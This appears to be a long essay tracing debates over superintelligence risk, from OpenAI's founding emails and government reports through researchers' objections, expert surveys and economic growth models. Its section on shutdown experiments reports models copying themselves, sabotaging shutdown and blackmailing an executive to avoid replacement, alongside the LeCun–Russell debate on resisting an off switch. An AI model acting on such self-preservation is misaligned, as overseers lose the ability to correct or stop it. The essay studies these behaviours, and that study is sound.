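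OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015. That morning Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin." In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

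Altman's blog post is mostly about a machine that nobody controls, while Musk's emails about DeepMind are mostly about the wrong people controlling one. A laboratory can reduce the second danger just by winning the race, but it can reduce the first only if it also knows how to build a safe system. Altman had written in March that nobody yet knew how to implement the rules he wanted such a system to follow.

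Musk gave others the same reason. In April 2016 a New York Times assistant asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical." Musk replied that it was wise to be cautious and to keep the power of AI out of the hands of any one company or person, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Fortune (2023) reported that he was still describing OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

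The emails are unusually good evidence that the argument affected an investment, because the founders wrote most of them years before the lawsuit. They don't show that the argument was the only motive. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract talent. The parties to the lawsuit also had reasons to release some messages and not others.

### A hard takeoff and a less open OpenAI

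Openness was part of OpenAI's public appeal, and it drew an early objection from people who took Bostrom seriously. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. Many groups would then have systems of about the same strength, and the main worry would be who owned them. But he asked what would happen in a "hard", or fast, takeoff, in which a system might go from the intelligence of a cow to something far beyond that within a month or so.

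Altman responded to the danger of a malicious user by saying that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. In the copy of the essay that the Future of Life Institute published, Alexander replied that both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave." He meant that who controls such a system matters only if someone can control it.

On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, whom Musk had helped recruit from Google, answered within the hour. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, he summarized the concern that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous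 person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science," to which Musk replied, "Yup."

Sutskever reasoned from what would follow if there were a hard takeoff, without saying that he expected one. He also argued for publishing in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI quoted his conclusion and Musk's "Yup" in a March 2024 blog post as evidence that Musk had never expected the company to give everything away. The post's main text leaves out the sentence about a hard takeoff, but OpenAI released the email with the post, and VentureBeat singled out that sentence as one of the revealing details.

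OpenAI did not keep the idea entirely private. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling Wired that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for instance with a dangerous technology. He also planned to say that many agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check." That defense works in a slow takeoff, but Sutskever's case for secrecy was about a fast one. A company can hold both views if it publishes early and stops later, but it has to recognize when to stop, and that moment is easy to miss in a fast takeoff.

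### From danger to a reason to build

Altman's step from "this is dangerous" to "we should build it first" depends on more than the danger. It also depends on the premise that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, as Vinge had argued in 1993. The other premises are that the first builder will have great influence over what follows, that a new laboratory would use that influence better than Google would, and that its entry would not make the race much more dangerous.

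Critics of OpenAI mostly attack the last premise. They say that warnings of danger sped up the race by persuading rich and capable people to join it. A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let g be the chance of disaster if Google wins, n the chance if the newcomer wins, and p the newcomer's chance of winning. Let r be the amount by which the race itself raises the danger, whoever wins, because both sides hurry. Entering the race then lowers the overall danger only if

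p × (g − n) > r.

Take invented numbers. If disaster is 20% likely under Google and 10% likely under the newcomer, and each is equally likely to win, entry helps as long as racing adds less than five percentage points. If the newcomer has only one chance in ten, racing must add less than one point. By this reasoning, founders who thought they were badly outgunned should have worried more about speeding things up, not less. (The formula leaves out other benefits that a new laboratory might bring, such as safety research that its rivals adopt.)

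Nobody has measured r, but the emails contain evidence that OpenAI increased competition for researchers. The day after the launch, it raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman to go higher, warning that without the best researchers they would "get whipped by Deepmind." Tallinn's account of how OpenAI and other rivals undid Hassabis's plan to stop and work on safety also suggests that the competition did harm.

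However, Google and Facebook were spending heavily before OpenAI existed, which is why $100 million sounded hopeless to Musk. Both had commercial reasons to continue, and another competitor might have appeared anyway. OpenAI's early budget was also small compared with theirs. The objection is stronger for the years after OpenAI began to raise billions.

OpenAI's founders did not at first expect to need billions of dollars a year. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas mattered more than large clusters of computers. By early 2017, according to OpenAI's later account, the founders had concluded that they would need that much. That summer Musk and the others agreed to set up a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024), in a second release that December, says Musk then demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

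The fear that had helped to start OpenAI now divided its founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a letter that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, 2017. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person across the range of mental tasks. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create such a dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their own decisions. Musk answered that he had had enough, and he left the board in February 2018.

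Musk later sued over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on May 18, 2026, a jury found he had filed too late and did not rule on the merits. The judge then dismissed his claims, according to DW.

### Washington: "little impact on current policy"

Governments took up the argument in 2016, and two of them published reports on it on the same day, October 12. The White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for information. The report fairly summarizes the idea of an intelligence explosion and the fear that people would lose control, but concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy."

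The council's reason was that a government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some research on longer-term ones. It added in a footnote that explosive growth in intelligence was far from certain and perhaps impossible, and that machine intelligence might keep increasing gradually even after passing the human level.

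The two sets of policies are the same only while self-improving programs are a long way off. Research on reliable systems is useful either way, but a government that thought the fears groundless would have no reason to make a person approve each round of a program's self-improvement, as Altman had proposed. The council thought such programs were distant, and its cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to people's within 20 years. Yet the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Both estimates can be right only if the odds rise very steeply between 2036 and 2040.

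President Obama took a similar view in a Wired interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He said he had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" and thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence. He said that if it was three or five decades away, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out," which is a reasonable plan for a slow takeoff but not for a fast one.

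The council asked researchers which signs to watch for. Some suggested a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all of a person's housecleaning. Others suggested a single method that replaced several separate ones, or progress in transferring what a system learned in one field to another. The field later converged on the transformer, which looks a lot like a single method replacing several.

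Many who wrote to the White House wanted officials to worry less. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence said that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, though it also called for urgent research on safety and for possible limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery complained about "celebrity non-experts." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. This misreads Bostrom's argument, which requires only that machines be skilled at achieving goals.

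MIRI nevertheless called the report "very promising" because it acknowledged the discussion and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison of AI with advances in mobile computing and suspected that its writers knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

### Westminster: too soon for rules

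The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry in March 2016, after the British government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. In its report, it mentions superintelligence only briefly, quoting Hawking and his co-authors, and notes that people still debate whether general AI is possible. Most of the report concerns jobs, skills, bias, privacy and liability.

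Where the committee did discuss safety and control, it treated them as engineering problems. Witnesses told it that traditional ways of checking software do not work for systems that keep learning after release. It pointed to work by DeepMind and Oxford on a "kill switch," code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid interruption. This work addresses a small, practical version of the worry about instrumental convergence. The committee also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Amodei and researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, which the White House report discusses too. The paper deals with faults such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess instead of removing it. Officials could support research on such faults without taking a position on an intelligence explosion.

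The committee decided it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations." In a statement quoted in Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*, its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said that science fiction was "slowly becoming science fact" and that scrutiny should begin at once. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for data science. Among other duties, the commission would advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. Bostrom's institute, together with the Future of Life Institute and two allied groups, had asked for something similar in a joint submission, modeled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into test-tube babies.

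## From 2015: objections from machine-learning researchers

Many of the people who build AI systems thought Bostrom was wrong, and from 2015 some of the best known explained why. Some doubted that AI could improve itself very fast, some that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, and some that it would resist shutdown. Others thought the question was premature.

### Overpopulation on Mars

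Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he compared working to stop AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He said the problem might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he did not know how to work on it productively now.

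Ng's comparison concerns only when to work on the problem, so it doesn't refute any of the four claims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that the right time to start also depends on how long a solution takes. He wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

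Russell's asteroid analogy makes his case for early research look stronger than it is, because engineers would know what they had to deflect. Nobody in 2015 knew how a dangerous AI would work, so early research might have addressed the wrong problems. But some problems were general enough to study anyway, such as how to keep an AI from learning to resist interruption, the problem behind DeepMind and Oxford's "kill switch."

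Ng thought human-level AI was far away and would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people. That evidence is now out of date. Ng was right that people learn differently, since language models still need far more text than any person reads, but the models translate fluently despite that difference.

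### Chollet: intelligence in its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued against the claim about fast self-improvement in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." Yudkowsky quoted much of it and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. An octopus's brain is specialized for life as an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not keep it alive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human culture never develop normal human abilities. He concluded that nobody could make a mind arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone, because its body and environment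 would have to develop along with it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed by this use of the theorem, which Aaronson called trivial. Yudkowsky explained what is wrong with it by means of a coin that may be biased. An old rule of Laplace's estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at about two-thirds. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. With a biased coin, it learns the bias. The theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, most of which have no patterns to learn, but the real world has many. One method can therefore be much more general than another in the real world, where people, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon.

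Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that human brains all have nearly the same size and design, so differences among people reveal little about what other designs could do. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook human players after three days of training. That is good evidence about Go, which has fixed rules and lets a program play millions of games quickly, but much of science has neither advantage.

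One of Chollet's supporting claims is now out of date. He wrote that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks," but a single language model today can translate, write software and prove theorems.

### Friction

Chollet had a better argument, that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Good manufacturing robots help make better ones, and rich investors can use their returns to get richer. In each case, he said, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck. He considered science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

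In the notation of the worked example, progress at a constant pace means φ = 0, so past discoveries do not speed up new ones. The number of scientists also grew over the century, which would make the true value of φ even lower. However, progress in physics has no agreed unit. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science but blamed bureaucracy and the need to teach every new scientist from scratch, whereas an AI could copy its knowledge.

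Yudkowsky also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but steady exponential growth corresponds to φ = 1, and an explosion requires φ above 1. Yudkowsky did accept that bottlenecks would slow progress. He suggested that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers did not speed up, progress might be only 50 times faster.

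Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned the idea of friction into a simulation. An agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, so each test succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r.

Greater intelligence, represented by a higher β, helps the agent choose a test but does not shorten the test. Suppose a superintelligent agent has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses get rarer, this ratio approaches 9 but never exceeds it. When each test took 100 units of time, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units to finish, compared with 9.4 when each test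 took one unit.

The limit of 9 is just the ratio of two values of β that Luuk chose. The model also leaves out the possibility that a cleverer scientist would design quicker or more informative tests. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although training a large model can take months.

Skeptics can still say that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that experiments in self-improvement brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then leveled off. He also compared rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the best score rose by 16.1 points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. The comparison is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because gains must shrink as scores approach the 100% limit.

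Limited self-improvement exists. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes. The paper adds that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

### Brooks on predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, published an essay in 2017 on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017) quotes his view that mistaken predictions make people fear things "that are not going to happen," including the Singularity and an AI that tries to destroy humanity because its values differ from ours.

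Two of the errors concern fast self-improvement. People assume that an exponential trend will continue, although such trends usually reach a limit. They also see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the general competence a person would need to do it. Another error, which Brooks has since pointed out again, is to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone first shows that it works.

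Brooks also expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, in a world already long experienced with somewhat weaker machines. His view is close to Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff. It also counts against the claim that a mistake would be permanent, because people would have made smaller mistakes first.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to forecasts about robots, which somebody has to build, sell and repair, but a weaker one to forecasts about software that improves itself inside a company's own data center and does not need customers. Forecasters also do not always overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions from a group, most of whom expected human-level AI by 2040, and found that their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But those forecasts covered only a year, and Brooks was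 mainly concerned with much longer ones.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The answer Russell heard most often from AI researchers was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. In 2019 Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that a machine would not mind being switched off. Animals evolved a survival instinct through natural selection, they wrote, but AI did not evolve and so has no such instinct unless someone builds one in. They added that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do." Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals but live mostly alone.

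LeCun and Zador rejected instrumental convergence but came close to endorsing orthogonality, since they said that machine intelligence could serve whatever goals people set. They also thought that worry about a takeover distracted people from more likely harms, such as weapons and lost jobs.

Russell answered on Facebook, in an exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but it can press a button to disable the person first. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however small the chance of shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. It needs no instinct or emotion to choose this plan.

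A little algebra shows what they disagreed about. Let the coffee be worth 1, let q be the chance that the person switches the robot off, and let c be everything the robot loses by preventing that. The robot can expect 1 − q if it leaves the person alone and 1 − c if it does not, so it presses the button when

q > c.

Russell sets c at zero in his example, which makes his conclusion certain. LeCun and Zador mostly gave reasons to expect a large c. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a penalty for harming people, and incompetent to leave out a way of adding new penalties later. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power. Zador said that attacking people invites retaliation, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could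 protect its off switch without hurting anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

Russell doubted that designers could list every harm that needs a penalty. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks after bad effects appeared, Russell took this as proof that a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as an ordinary case of people finding a mistake and fixing it, and both descriptions are accurate. By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee all the consequences of an objective, and said the disagreement was about the risk of building a powerful system whose objective people could no longer change. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, because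 the remaining 0.1% could be the end of humanity.

LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, since developers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to any objective. That was true in 2019, but as Luuk notes, AI agents now browse the web, use other software and run code on their own.

### Common sense and human-like goals

Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to orthogonality. Russell quotes Brooks as saying that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replied that the program might understand those problems and still have no reason to care. He argued that making a self-driving car a better driver does not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

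Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by eliminating people. She thought it made no sense to imagine a machine with superhuman general intelligence but no common sense. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that a generally intelligent machine's goals would likewise develop with its other abilities as it lived in human society. She thought its values and social judgment would restrain it, but admitted that she could not prove this. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she supported her argument with research suggesting that even abstract human concepts depend on the body.

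Mitchell's argument does little to show that Bostrom's machine is impossible, because facts about human brains do not limit every possible mind. It is a stronger objection to the claim that someone is likely to build one by accident. But even if common sense and emotions come with general intelligence, they do not guarantee good aims, since con artists have both.

Language models have since acquired a good deal of common sense from text, without having bodies. This counts against Mitchell's emphasis on the body, but it supports her doubt that intelligent machines would take instructions too literally. If a current model is asked to fix the climate, its answer will reflect the fact that people don't want to die. Her forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" looks much less plausible now.

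### What researchers say in surveys

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, used a poll to test whether experts shared Bostrom's fears. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and Etzioni's one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts thought AI was a threat to humanity.

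In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni's poll had not asked whether superintelligence was a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They added that the same figures could support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni's poll measured, but Bostrom's surveys also had a low response rate.

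AI Impacts has since run larger surveys of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) included a version of the intelligence-explosion argument, that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About three in ten respondents thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and about half thought it unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, therefore says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse it.

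In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part in the survey. One question was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

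These numbers show that some people in the field also fear extinction, but they are poor estimates of the danger. The same respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, yet gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. Researchers can also be skilled at building AI without being familiar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* puts the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" at 21%.

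Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of catastrophe from below 0.01% for LeCun to above 95% for Yudkowsky. *Will AI kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the probability of human extinction at about 50%.

Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor that out of concern about misuse or lost jobs, without expecting machines to escape control.

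### Experiments on shutdown

LeCun and Russell argued about an imaginary robot, but researchers can now put real models in similar situations. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers planned to replace it. He concluded that the chatbot did not want to be shut down.

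Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traced this kind of story to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Apollo had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. It also gave the model a message saying that its replacement would not pursue that goal, and information on how it might copy itself. In terms of the coffee robot, the instructions made q close to 1 and c close to 0. The tests support Russell's point that a goal can be enough, but they are weak evidence of how models behave under ordinary instructions.

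Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a test in 2025 without such an extreme command. It gave models simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. EA Crux Project reports a rate above 90% for Grok 4, a model from Musk's xAI.

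The drop from 79 to 7 supports LeCun's view that a simple safeguard can remove most of the problem. The remaining 7 support Russell, since o3 had been instructed to comply and nobody had given it survival as a goal. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so o3 may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to get around, without any plan to survive.

Also in 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in invented office scenarios. In one, a model working as an email assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and found compromising information about him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead anyway, which counts against Brooks and Mitchell's expectation that understanding would bring restraint.

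Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office. In a variant, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. The opposite pattern would have been more likely if the model had only been acting out an obvious fiction. But a model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behavior.

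*Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) denies that existing AI systems fear shutdown, but Russell never claimed that they do. Mitchell's objection is more relevant. She told Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them, so she sees no reason to assume an intelligent machine would. She also said that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing."

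## 2015 to 2024: economists turn the explosion into growth models

An intelligence explosion would change output, wages and profits, which governments have measured for decades. From 2015, economists therefore replaced Good's verbal argument with conditions that could be tested against data. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize, began *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) with the price of computing. The cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, yet economic growth had not sped up.

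Nordhaus's explanation was that the economy "does not run on bits alone." People need food, and factories need labor, energy and materials as well as information. Cheap computing can transform the economy only if it can replace these other inputs. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. If it is above 1, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of spending and comes to dominate. If it is below 1, that share shrinks, and growth depends increasingly on the input that is hard to improve.

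Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed amount of labor, and information capital (such as computers and software) that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital eventually takes nearly all income, but wages also soar because total output grows so fast.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked for signs of one in American data. His revised paper, Nordhaus (2017), reports six tests. The second involves total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital and a rough measure of technology.

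| Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Estimates lie close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Total factor productivity grows ever faster | Its growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share has risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
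| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | The share is rising, mainly because of software and research | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | Productivity growth in those industries shows no broad rise | Negative |

The 2015 version had a slightly different list, with five negative results out of seven. Even the positive results pointed to a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant.

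The negative results are good evidence that no singularity was under way by 2014. The date of 2100 is much weaker, because it extends a straight line from about 15 years of data, and a self-reinforcing process would not follow a straight line. Nordhaus himself called such projections "primitive". His simulation also leaves out the feedback that Good described. Information capital improves by the same 10% a year however much of it there is, so nothing in the simulation corresponds to AI doing AI research. Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, said that other models were possible but Nordhaus's set a good standard for them.

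Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It follows 12 indicators and reported "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 1, 2026. Two indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence, but output growth and both measures of productivity growth were in their normal range. In February, Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) had reported a more hopeful reading, after productivity growth doubled in 2025.

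The Stanford lab dropped three of the tests that Nordhaus published in 2021. It dropped the capital-output ratio because a fully automated economy would eventually get more output from each unit of capital, so the ratio could fall on the way to a singularity. His negative result on that test may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones added automated research to the models. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. Production consists of many tasks, and machines do the ones that people have learned to automate. They usually assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Every task is then essential, and the slowest ones are weak links that limit total output.

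In 1967 William Baumol described what economists call the cost disease. He observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Spending moves to work that is hard to speed up, and the growth of the whole economy then depends on how fast that work improves.

Take an elasticity of one half, and suppose AI multiplies output by X in nine tasks out of ten while the tenth stays as it was. Total output, starting from 1, becomes

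1 / (0.9/X + 0.1).

A tenfold improvement in the nine tasks raises total output 5.3 times, and a hundredfold improvement raises it 9.2 times. Even an infinite improvement raises it only tenfold. If people leave the automated tasks to work on the tenth, the limit is higher but still finite. Jones later pointed out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive.

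Weak links can keep growth steady even when almost all tasks are automated. In one simulation, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a constant rate and capital's share of income stays near one third. The model shows how further automation could fail to cause an explosion in growth, just as past automation did.

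The outcome changes when nothing is left for people to do. If machines can do every task in making goods, the growth rate itself rises as technology improves. If they can do every task in research, output can reach infinity in finite time. Let A be the stock of ideas and K the stock of machines that do the research. New ideas then arrive at the rate

dA/dt = K × A^s,

where s is positive if existing ideas make new ones easier to find and negative if they make them harder to find. Better ideas raise output, and output pays for more machines, so K grows along with A. The equation therefore behaves roughly like dA/dt = A^(1+s). In the notation of the worked example above, φ = 1 + s, and an explosion requires s above zero. (Aghion and colleagues use the letter φ for s.)

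Output can become infinite even without complete automation. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in both production and research is enough, provided ideas raise output strongly enough. Charles Jones has marked the last step of the published proof as wrong in his own copy of the chapter, but the economist Philip Trammell, who found the error, supplied a correct proof. If the elasticity is even slightly below 1, however, a few tasks that only people can do are enough to prevent the explosion. Nordhaus's first test shows how hard it is to tell such values apart, although he measured substitution between labor and capital, not between tasks.

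Aghion and colleagues also raise two objections that would apply even if machines could do everything. One is that good ideas may run out, like fish in a pond. An AI could absorb far more existing knowledge than any scientist, which would remove one obstacle to research, but "it would not change what is in the pond." The other is that physical limits may remain. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve. If electricity is essential, that limit would constrain even a superintelligence.

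### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the decline in research productivity, which it defines as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in this field fell by about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and companies.

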